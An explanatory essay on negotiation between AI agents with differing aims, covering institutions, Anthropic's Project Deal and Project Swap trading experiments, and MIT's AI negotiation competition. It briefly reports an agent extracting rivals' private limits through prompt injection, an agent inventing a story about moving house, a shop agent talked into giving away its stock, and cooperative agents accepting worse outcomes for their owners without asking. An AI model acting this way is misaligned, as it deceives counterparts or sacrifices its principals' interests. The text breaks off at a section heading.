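# Communication and negotiation between AI agents with differing aims: what human institutions can and cannot tell us

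## Why AI agents with different aims will meet, and what human institutions do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents increasingly deal with other agents whose principals have different aims. For example, a buyer and a seller may each want a better price, two travellers may want the same hotel room, or two developers may want different versions of the same program. People have long dealt with others whose aims differ from their own, and have built markets, contracts, courts and competition law to help them do it. Most predictions about how agents will treat each other start from those institutions. It is still largely unknown how well these predictions hold.

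### Where the encounters come from

AI agents with different aims can meet without anyone arranging it, because a shopper may send out an agent to buy while a shop separately sets one up to sell. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a user in the near future who asks an assistant for a reliable sedan under $35,000. The assistant contacts three dealerships and talks to their sales agents. Much of the infrastructure for this already exists. Shared protocols such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol let agents from different makers exchange messages and use outside tools. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take these standards, along with the number of new agents, as a sign that a new economic layer is inevitable. That seems a little strong, since a protocol makes an exchange possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to start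 one.

Software projects bring agents together without any buying or selling. When several agents edit the same codebase, one may overwrite what another has written. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names shared codebases and markets as the places where agents are taking on work, and calls an increase in real-world interactions between them "imminent".

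Even agents with the same owner can be given conflicting aims. One manager might tell an agent to cut the company's server bill while another tells a different agent to make the website faster, neither knowing about the other's request. Behaviour that Anthropic saw in real deployments inspired its experiment on incompatible instructions.

### What agents did in 2026, and what remains a forecast

*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. About two in ten organisations were scaling coding agents, the kind most likely to meet in a shared codebase.

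Firms differ in how much they let agents do alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56 per cent either let certain software changes go live after automated checks, without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. Differences in who answered probably explain part of such a steep fall in one month, but it gives little sign that firms are rushing to remove human review.

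Procurement is the clearest case of AI negotiation already in use. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that strike binding deals with suppliers. Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. But PYMNTS mentions no agents on the suppliers' side, so the AI negotiators may well be dealing with people.

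Shopping attracted bigger promises, but agents accounted for little of the spending over the Black Friday weekend in 2026. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025, which suggests that agents accounted for about one dollar in two thousand. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) also reports that autonomous agents made under 1 per cent of transactions.

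Two other figures are more hopeful, but there are reasons to be cautious about both. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own merchant network, shows agent orders at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, presumably from a tiny base. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91 per cent rise in AI traffic to US shops, but this counts people who clicked on a link, not agents.

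This is partly because agents still shop badly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Only 23 per cent of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. Some shops also block outside agents, and *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon is one of them. In any case, an agent that buys goods at the listed price has not negotiated with anyone.

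Deals between AI agents are still rare enough to make news. Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, reported the announcement of Russia's first cross-border deal between two AI agents, one Russian and one Indian. Most other evidence comes from experiments such as Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded on behalf of Anthropic's employees.

The expectation that this will change rests more on argument than on data. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the argument most fully. They classify possible agent economies by origin, meaning whether someone designs the economy or it grows unplanned as people adopt agents, and by permeability, meaning how much the agent and human economies affect each other. They argue that, without intervention, agent economies will tend to become unplanned and highly permeable, because permeability results from everyone's choices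 together and no single actor controls it. Amazon, for example, can close its own site to outside agents, but it cannot make that choice for anyone else.

In one of their scenarios, two assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. One gives up the booking, the other pays it in a currency made for agents, and the first spends the money on a request that matters more to its user. Because haggling takes an agent few resources, Tomašev and colleagues think principals will want more and more of it, and they foresee "high-frequency negotiation" similar to high-frequency trading. They worry about who would gain, and cite early experiments in which the more capable assistant got its user the better deal. All of this depends on people letting agents make such decisions, and the November figures show that most shoppers have not.

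### A team and a bargain

Many agents work together without conflicting aims. If a company sets ten agents to look for bugs in ten files, all ten have the same goal, and their difficulties are in dividing up the files and keeping track of which bugs have already been found.

A mixed-motive situation is one in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the sedan example, suppose the buyer's agent will pay up to $35,000 and the dealer's agent will accept no less than $31,000. Each agent's limit is its reservation price, the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. If these limits reflect what the car is worth to the buyer and what it costs the dealer, a sale creates $4,000 of value, known as the gains from trade. At a price of *p* dollars, the buyer gains 35,000 − *p* and the dealer gains *p* − 31,000. These gains always add up to $4,000, so the price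 only determines how the buyer and dealer split that amount.

Both agents therefore want a sale, but the seller's agent wants a higher price and the buyer's agent a lower one. Each has a reason to hide its reservation price and exaggerate its other options. If both take this too far, they may walk away from a deal that would have left both principals better off.

### What institutions do about it

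An institution is a lasting set of rules for how parties deal with each other, with some way of upholding them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) counts both informal, decentralised norms and formal, centralised legal systems as institutions. A used-car trade relies on both kinds for four things.

They make the parties identifiable. Company registers, licences and signatures tell the buyer who is selling and tell a court whom to summon afterwards.

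Human institutions make statements credible. A dealer can say that a car has never crashed even if it has, and the buyer cannot check on the spot. A warranty makes the dealer's word more credible because it costs more to offer on a bad car than on a good one, and a law against fraud also helps. Anthropic observes that courts, markets and reputation change what people stand to gain from lying or from believing too easily, without making anyone a better judge of truth. As a result, mistakes in either direction tend to come to light.

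Human institutions help people make commitments, which are promises or threats that the other side has reason to believe they will carry out. Deposits and enforceable contracts provide that reason. Without them, a buyer would hesitate to pay on Monday for a car due on Friday.

Human institutions also settle disputes. Most sales never reach a judge, but both sides bargain knowing roughly what a judge would do, and that knowledge shapes even the deals that go well.

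These jobs lean on facts about people so ordinary that the rules seldom mention them:

- A person has one body and one lasting identity. The dealer who signed the contract last year is the one who answers for it this year. Reputation, a record of past conduct that affects how others treat its holder, needs the same continuity. An owner can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at will, as Anthropic points out.
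- Minds are private. The buyer's limit stays in the buyer's head until the buyer reveals it, and haggling, sealed bids and cross-examination all take this for granted. An agent's limit sits in written instructions, which somebody else might read or might trick the agent into repeating.
- People are slow. A swindler can cheat only so many customers before the first complaint arrives. AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for real-time human oversight, and Tomašev and colleagues recall the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers generally attribute to automated trading.
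- People judge differently, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If *n* judges make errors of variance σ², with correlation ρ between any two of them, their average has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With ρ at zero, a hundred judges cut the variance to a hundredth. With ρ at 0.9 they cut it by less than a tenth. Agents built on one model may be closer to the second case: in a test by Anthropic, 18 of 30 gave a branch of shared code exactly the same name.
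- People have something to lose, such as money, liberty or the good opinion of neighbours. Punishment deters them for that reason. It is much less clear what an agent loses when somebody shuts it down.

### Earlier thinking

Computer scientists took up automated negotiation in the 1990s. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) recounts that the field distinguished benevolent agents, which collaborate, from self-interested ones, which compete and need ways to reach agreement, and that by 1996 it had a body issuing message standards. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) took its title from the field's main idea, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) summarises as designing the rules rather than the negotiators. A designer can't control what strangers' agents want, but can choose rules under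 which honesty is the best strategy. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Bidding less may lose the item and never lowers the price a winner pays, while bidding more risks paying too much. But Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller each keep their valuation private, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Both results apply to software as well as people, provided the parties play well under the rules. The designers of 1994 could program their agents to do so, but nobody can simply assume that a language model will.

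In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues widened the subject from the rules to the agents themselves. They listed four things that cooperation needs: understanding of the other party, communication, commitment and institutions. In one of their examples, car A wants to cross several busy lanes, and car B will make room only if A commits to moving along rather than staying in B's lane. Both could gain, but A may have no way to make that commitment. They urged researchers to study agents with mixed motives as well as those with a common interest, because mixed motives make trust and deception a problem. They also warned that skill at cooperating can help a group exclude or coerce outsiders. Their background was in deep learning and reinforcement learning, and they expected agents to acquire these skills in specially built training environments. The agents now entering markets learned first from a vast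 amount of human writing, and people disagree about what follows from that.

### Two starting positions

On one view, human patterns of negotiation will carry over to AI agents. Models trained on people's letters, contracts and arguments have learned a good deal about how people bargain, and Tomašev and colleagues note that agents trained to mimic human decisions may pick up human biases too. The agents also serve human principals, who have bank accounts and can go to court. Developers are deliberately borrowing from human professions. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before letting its own agents negotiate. Some experimental evidence supports this view. PYMNTS describes a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in which warm agents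 consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones, as a teacher of human negotiation might expect.

Others expect the patterns to fail wherever agents differ from people in a way that matters to the institution. Anthropic argues that language models have inherited the content of human social history but not necessarily the dispositions it produced, and that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Some who share this view add that human history is a single sample, and so a weak basis for predicting anything else. The tournament also supports this view, since it exposed a risk that human negotiators don't face in quite the same form. One successful agent got its opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions through prompt injection, which means writing a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction.

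Much of the disagreement is about whether institutions constrain the agent or the principal behind it. If a dealership is legally liable for whatever its sales agents say, its ability to delete one and start another hardly matters, because the reputation and the assets belong to the dealership. Holding the principal liable works less well when nobody can trace an agent to its principal, or when the harm is done before the principal notices. It also helps little when two agents belong to the same company, since a company cannot sue itself.

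## Claude agents trading for Anthropic employees

Anthropic has run two experiments in which Claude agents bargained on behalf of its employees, first over household goods and later over books. The agents did the job of a human broker, such as an estate agent selling a family's house or a dealer bidding at auction for a collector. A broker learns what the client wants and then bargains with strangers to get it. People often use one when they lack the time, skill or nerve to bargain themselves.

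Human brokers rely heavily on conversation because a client's first instructions are nearly always incomplete. An estate agent told to find "a quiet flat with two bedrooms" will soon have questions, such as whether a busy road would matter if the bedrooms faced the garden. The client usually approves the deal before it becomes binding, which catches many of the remaining misunderstandings. Afterwards the client can judge the result, perhaps by asking what the neighbours paid, and can hire someone else next time.

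If AI agents resemble brokers, good ones should get better terms than poor ones, and clients should gradually move to the good ones. This assumes that clients can recognise a bad deal, and that broker and client work at about the same speed, so that a phone call in the middle of a negotiation causes little delay. But an AI agent can trade much faster than its owner can answer questions, and Anthropic observes that present institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. Owners may not want many questions anyway. In a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as weighing the quality of a decision against the effort saved, and an owner who has to answer a question about every offer saves little.

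### How Project Deal worked

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that ran for a week in December 2025 among 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid it out afterwards as a gift card, adding whatever the person's agent had earned and subtracting whatever it had spent. The experiment went as follows:

1. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate.
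2. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task, so that each participant had a personal agent.
3. Anthropic set up four separate copies of the market in Slack, a workplace chat program. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.
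4. The agents took turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language, and their owners could neither step in nor approve anything.
5. Participants saw the results of all four runs and answered a survey. Only then did Anthropic reveal that Run A was the real one, and people met to hand over the goods.

This design kept only the opening interview and removed the questions along the way and the final approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents like this.

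The agents in Run A made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They found possible partners, proposed prices and answered counteroffers without a fixed procedure. So agents can represent both sides of a simple sale, though how well they did it depended on the model.

### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic assigned the models at random in Runs B and C, so differences in people's belongings or haggling habits can't easily explain the gap between Opus and Haiku. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference, and researchers commonly call values below 0.05 statistically significant.

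| Outcome for the owner | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare the same item across runs and draw on all 782 deals in the four markets. A simpler comparison used 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed run and a Haiku agent sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011), but this figure doesn't account for the buyer's model.

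These sums are small, but the median item cost only $12. Each participant made between five and six deals in the real run, so at about $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost its owner roughly $14 over the week.

In one run, an Opus agent selling a folding bicycle asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another run, with the same two people as buyer and seller, a Haiku agent sold the bicycle for $38. An Opus agent also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid up its opening price of $60, while a Haiku agent asked for $40 and accepted $35. Anthropic chose these examples because they are striking, and the average gap is much smaller. Language models can also reply differently to the same message, so the bicycle's price might have changed in another run even with the same models.

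Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus agents were better at finding promising partners, the price estimates overstate how much better they were at haggling. That distinction would matter less to an agent's owner, who benefits from both skills.

Across the market as a whole, the price advantage almost disappears, because a price only divides the gains from a sale between buyer and seller. If both sides moved from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the seller's upgrade would raise the price by $2.68 and the buyer's would lower it by $2.45, a net rise of 23 cents. Each person has a reason to pay for the better agent, but if everyone does, they all trade at roughly the same prices as before and have also paid for the agent.

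The extra deals could be more valuable, because a worthwhile sale that would not otherwise have happened creates gains from trade. But in a mixed market, Opus agents may just have reached the good offers before the Haiku agents did. The real run, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals. The other three runs averaged about 199, although half the agents in two of them were expected to be Haiku. One run is weak evidence, but these totals give no sign that better agents increased the number of deals across the whole market.

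### What the owners noticed

Participants with Haiku agents got worse prices than those with Opus agents, but rated their deals about as fair. They scored each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' 4.06. Anthropic calls the implication "uncomfortable", because people with weaker agents in a real market might never find out that they were losing money.

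The evidence that nobody noticed is weaker than the evidence on prices. An average rating near 4 can also come from high and low ratings that cancel out. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus deals, though the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic also asked people to rank everything their agents had bought and sold in each run. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. The usual test would have counted this as significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Owners may therefore have moderately preferred Opus, but the survey was too small to confirm it.

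Some of the 11 may also have had a good reason for their choice. The runs produced different collections of goods, and a person might sensibly choose to overpay for a lamp they want rather than get a bargain on one they don't.

Even so, the participants were better placed than almost any real client to notice a difference. They saw four results for the same belongings and instructions, whereas someone who sells a bicycle through an agent sees one price. If a $2.50 difference was hard to recognise with four results, a client with only one would find it harder.

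### What the agents did not know

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately. But buying a duplicate was also a mistake. A human broker would have avoided it by asking one question, and the participant would have caught it if he had been able to approve the purchase.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and agreed swaps with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy over the summer.

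Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each participant's ranking with their agent's. Ten books make 45 pairs, and agents and their owners ordered 61 per cent of these pairs the same way. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. The agents scored 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

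Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a short conversation, and perhaps it is, since people can't say much about their taste in five minutes. But it also means that an agent choosing between two books for its owner would pick the wrong one almost four times in ten.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their owners. Suppose, for example, that an owner would rate the best obtainable book 9 out of 10. The agent misjudges the owner's taste and tries to get a book the owner would rate 5, but ends up with one the owner would rate 4. The owner has lost four points because of the agent's ignorance and one because of its trading, so a more skilful negotiator could have recovered only one of the five.

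Having the agent ask more questions would help with the other four, but it would take up the owner's time. Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价* (2026), relaying Financial Times reporting. The company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would help settle later arguments about what the owner had asked for, but it would not have stopped the agent from buying the snowboard, because the owner hadn't thought to mention the one he already had.

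Employees' attention can be scarce at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. Most of this was ordinary office work and programming, and a market would differ in detail, but an agent that has to wait for its owner while others bid may lose the item.

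Approving finished deals takes much less time than answering questions throughout. A typical participant in Project Deal made five or six deals, and could have checked them all in about as many minutes. That would have been enough to stop the purchase of the second snowboard. It would have done much less for the owner of the bicycle, who might well have approved a sale at $38 without knowing that $65 was possible. Approval works when the owner already has the information the agent lacks, as people do about their own belongings and tastes. It is a poor safeguard against a bad price, because the owner would need to know what a better agent could have got.

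### Whether the instructions made a difference

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a gentle agent, including one who wanted colleagues to think he was nice and "not a haggler". Another participant told Claude to negotiate hard and begin with low offers. Judging by the results, these instructions made little difference.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

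The agents took some account of what their owners wanted. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act throughout the market. This agent bought the folding bicycle for $65. In its advertisement, it had announced that it had up to $100 to spend and called a bike its "last hope", which few human brokers would do in an opening message.

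The result on aggression is tentative. Participants chose their own instructions, so people who asked for a tough agent may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Claude also judged from the interviews which instructions counted as aggressive. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompted their agents did affect the results.

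Project Swap was a better test because Anthropic itself varied the instructions. It re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions, and again the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. But according to 凤凰网, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their owners, while some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their lists so that everyone could get one.

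Whether those cooperative agents did their job depends on what their owners wanted. Someone who asks for a friendly agent because the other traders are colleagues may be happy to give way, but a client who wanted the best available book would have reason to complain if a broker gave it up for the good of the group without asking. The experiments alone can't show whether a softer or tougher style is generally better. Bargaining tournaments between AI agents test this more directly.

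### Colleagues, small sums and a single developer

Project Deal took place under unusually friendly conditions. The participants were volunteers from the same company who knew they would meet to hand over the goods. A seller who described a broken lamp as perfect would have had to face the buyer at the exchange, and probably again at work. The agents had no reputations of their own to protect, but their owners did. Much of the market's honesty therefore came from the participants being coworkers, and its success is only weak evidence of how agents would behave when acting for strangers.

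No one had much reason to cheat over a $12 item either, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Even so, agents sometimes made things up. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, one apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. This did no harm between colleagues, and the day with the dog went ahead, but the same habit could do real harm if an agent were advertising a used car.

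A friendly market also doesn't show how an agent fares when the other side is looking for weaknesses. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The case is not directly comparable because the agent was dealing with people rather than other agents, but it shows that closing 186 deals with well-meaning partners doesn't mean an agent can protect itself against anyone.

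All the agents in Project Deal came from Anthropic, too. Models from one developer may share habits that make agreement easier, such as splitting the difference, as the two agents did over the bicycle. When one agent said it was buying 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, the seller's agent responded warmly to the idea of them going to "a fellow Claude". An agent from another company might have responded differently. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are also a year old, and we can't use the gap between them to estimate the gap between any two models on sale now.

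The best-supported finding is that a stronger model gets better terms. Friendly colleagues and low stakes affected the owners of Opus and Haiku agents alike, so they can't explain a difference between the two groups. Project Swap, which used different goods and many more repetitions, also found that the model made a substantial difference. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so the result suits it commercially, which is a reason for caution. But the experiment's randomised design and published estimates make the finding easier to check, and Anthropic points to a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and others that reached similar conclusions about model size. The exact dollar figures are less likely to apply elsewhere. In a market where people try to cheat, owners could lose much more by using a weak agent.

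Agents' difficulty in learning their owners' wishes probably also carries over, since it doesn't depend on anyone being hostile. The 61 per cent figure applies only to books and five-minute chats. An assistant that had read someone's messages for a year would presumably do better, though the owner would give up a lot of privacy. The evidence is weakest on demand. In Project Deal's survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service, but employees of an AI company who volunteered for an AI experiment are not typical shoppers.

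### Why changing agents may not help

Clients can leave a broker they are dissatisfied with, and the risk of losing business gives brokers a reason to do better, which protects even clients who never leave. This protection depends on clients being dissatisfied when they are served badly, and in Project Deal the owners with weaker agents were about as satisfied as everyone else.

An owner would need a long time to discover the problem from experience. Suppose, generously, that the owner knows the fair price of every item, and that prices vary around it by about $10 for reasons unrelated to the agent. By a common rule of thumb, the owner can tell a steady loss of $2.50 per deal from bad luck once the loss is at least twice the standard error, which is the $10 variation divided by the square root of the number of deals. That takes (2 × 10 / 2.5)², or 64 deals. At the rate of the real run, 64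 deals would take about 12 weeks of continuous trading, and most people sell things like bicycles only occasionally.

Reviews from other customers would not necessarily help either. They can show which agents are rude or buy the wrong snowboard, but not a loss that none of the reviewers noticed. If a website had published the fairness ratings from Project Deal, customers would have seen practically no difference between Haiku and Opus.

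Human clients have a version of this problem too. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that estate agents in the Chicago area sold their own homes for about 3.7 per cent more than comparable homes belonging to clients, and left them on the market about nine and a half days longer. An estate agent receives only a small share of any increase in a client's price, so it often makes sense for the agent to take a decent offer quickly. Most clients had no way to know what they had missed. People do not reliably spot bad representation by human agents either, but societies have added other protections, such as public records of house prices and a representative's legal duties to the client.

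But the cause was different in Project Deal. Haiku earned no commission and had no reason to hurry. It got worse prices because it was a less capable model, and a rule against conflicts of interest would not have changed that. Owners would need to know how well an agent bargains before they rely on it. This is easier to test with software than with people, because a developer can send two models into the same market and compare the results, as Anthropic did, whereas nobody can sell the same house twice under identical conditions. For now, though, the developer holds that information, and a company that profits from selling a weaker agent has little reason to tell its customers what the agent costs them.

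## Bargaining tournaments between AI agents

In a bargaining tournament, each agent negotiates with every other agent over the same goods. The organisers set both sides' limits in advance, so they know how good each deal was, while the owners in Project Deal could only guess. This makes tournaments the best test so far of whether advice for human negotiators also works for AI agents.

### What research on people predicts

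A buyer and a seller can agree on any price between their reservation prices, which are the lowest the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay. This bargaining range depends largely on each side's outside option, meaning what they can do if the talks fail. Suppose the seller of a desk could sell it to a used-furniture shop for $60, and the buyer could get a similar one elsewhere for $100. The range runs from $60 to $100, and a deal creates $40 of gains. If the shop raises its offer to $80, the range shrinks to $80–$100 and its midpoint rises from $80 to $90, so the seller can expect a better price without haggling any better.

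People rarely know each other's limits, so the first offer often becomes an anchor, a number that pulls later offers towards it. Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found in 2001 that opening offers predict final prices. A seller who opens at $130 will probably get more for the desk than one who opens at $95. But Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues found in 2012 that an extreme first offer can offend people so much that they walk away.

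Negotiators can also create value by trading across several issues. Suppose delivery costs the seller $5 and is worth $25 to the buyer. If the buyer collects the desk and pays $80, each side gains $20. If the seller delivers it and charges $95, each side gains $30. They can find this trade only if one of them brings up delivery, and people talk more openly about their needs with someone they trust.

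This is one reason negotiation courses recommend warmth. Toughness, by contrast, should get a negotiator a larger share of whatever there is to divide. Researchers treat the two as separate qualities, so a negotiator can be friendly and still refuse to lower the price.

### Patience in an agent that does not tire

Patience is another source of bargaining power, and in 1982 Ariel Rubinstein worked out how much power it gives. In Rubinstein's game, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to a fraction *d* of what it was, called the discount factor. Each party knows how patient the other is.

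Suppose both parties are equally patient, and let *x* be the proposer's share. If the other party refuses, they propose in the next round and get *x*, which is worth only *dx* to them now. The first proposer therefore offers *dx*, the least the other will accept, and keeps 1 − *dx*. So *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). With *d* = 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or 52.6 per cent. If the seller of the desk goes first, the seller gets about $21 of the $40 in gains and the buyer about $19, so the price is $81.

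Being more patient than the other side helps much more than going first. If one party has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the patient one gets 94 per cent of the surplus when proposing first and still gets 84 per cent when proposing second.

People can be impatient because they are tired or have a train to catch, but an AI agent doesn't tire and bargains a round in seconds, so its impatience has to come from its principal's situation or instructions. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, distinguish two kinds of patience that a single discount factor used to cover. Economic patience reflects what waiting costs the principal, for example because a factory has run out of parts. Strategic patience is the discount factor that the principal writes into the agent's instructions, which can be any number the principal chooses. In their experiments, the patience settings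 accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the design could explain.

An owner can therefore easily get a better deal, at least until the other owner does the same. If both choose a discount factor of 0.99, the first proposer gets 50.3 per cent and neither gains much. Each agent in the experiments also knew both discount factors. In a real market, any agent could claim to be willing to wait forever, and the other side would have no obvious way to check.

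### Warmth and dominance in MIT's competition

Entrants in MIT's International AI Negotiations Competition, held in early 2025, each wrote instructions for an agent, which then negotiated with everyone else's. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports 278 entrants, 197 of whom reached the final round, and 180,098 negotiations. In the preliminary round, agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, they negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. The contracts covered several issues, so agents could benefit by conceding on one issue in exchange for a gain on another.

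Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the differences between agents came from their instructions. The organisers told each agent to pretend that it had "never learned anything about negotiation" and to rely on its entrant's advice. This setup is suited to studying instructions, but not to comparing their effect with that of the model. In Anthropic's Project Swap, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

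To measure style, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, give each set of instructions two scores from 0 to 100, one for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and one for dominance (firmness and standing up for one's own interests). One of the researchers also scored a random fifth of the instructions, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

Warm agents reached agreement more often in all four scenarios. In the rental negotiation, where a typical score was 1,900, an agent with 50 more points of warmth scored about 226 points higher on average. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, the same agent scored about 90 points lower. Warm agents gave away a little in each deal and made up for it by reaching more deals.

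The scoring explains why this worked so well. An agent that failed to agree received 500 points, while the averages imply that a completed rental deal was worth about 2,700. An agent therefore lost far more by failing to agree than by conceding 90 points. Warmth would have helped less if agents had scored more without a deal. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, who cautions that warmth may also matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives, because it will probably keep negotiating anyway.

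Dominance had no significant effect on whether agents reached a deal, but it could improve the terms they got. In the chair negotiation, agents gained about $4 more per completed deal for every 50 additional points of dominance. The effect was also positive in the employment negotiation, but in the other two negotiations it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of this fits human negotiation research, which finds that warmth helps people reach agreement and assertiveness helps them claim a larger share. That research also suggests that warmth helps people discover trades like the desk delivery, but among completed deals, warm agents created no more value than cold ones. The total value of employment deals varied by only about 2 per cent, so either the agents had already found nearly every worthwhile trade or they had all missed the same ones.

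MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in PNAS, describes two agents that illustrate the pattern. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both reaching agreements and gaining value.

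But warmth and dominance together explained at most 1 per cent of the variation in the points that agents earned in individual contract negotiations. As in Project Deal, people also chose their own instructions, so the warm instructions may have been better in other respects. After seeing the preliminary results, entrants on average made their agents colder and more dominant, perhaps because they didn't expect kindness to work on a machine.

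The researchers compare their result to Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which "nice" strategies, meaning those that never cheated first, did best. The comparison is looser than it sounds because Axelrod's players met repeatedly, while the MIT agents negotiated each deal as a single encounter and had no future cooperation to protect. Warmth also referred mostly to how the MIT agents talked.

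### Tactics with no human counterpart

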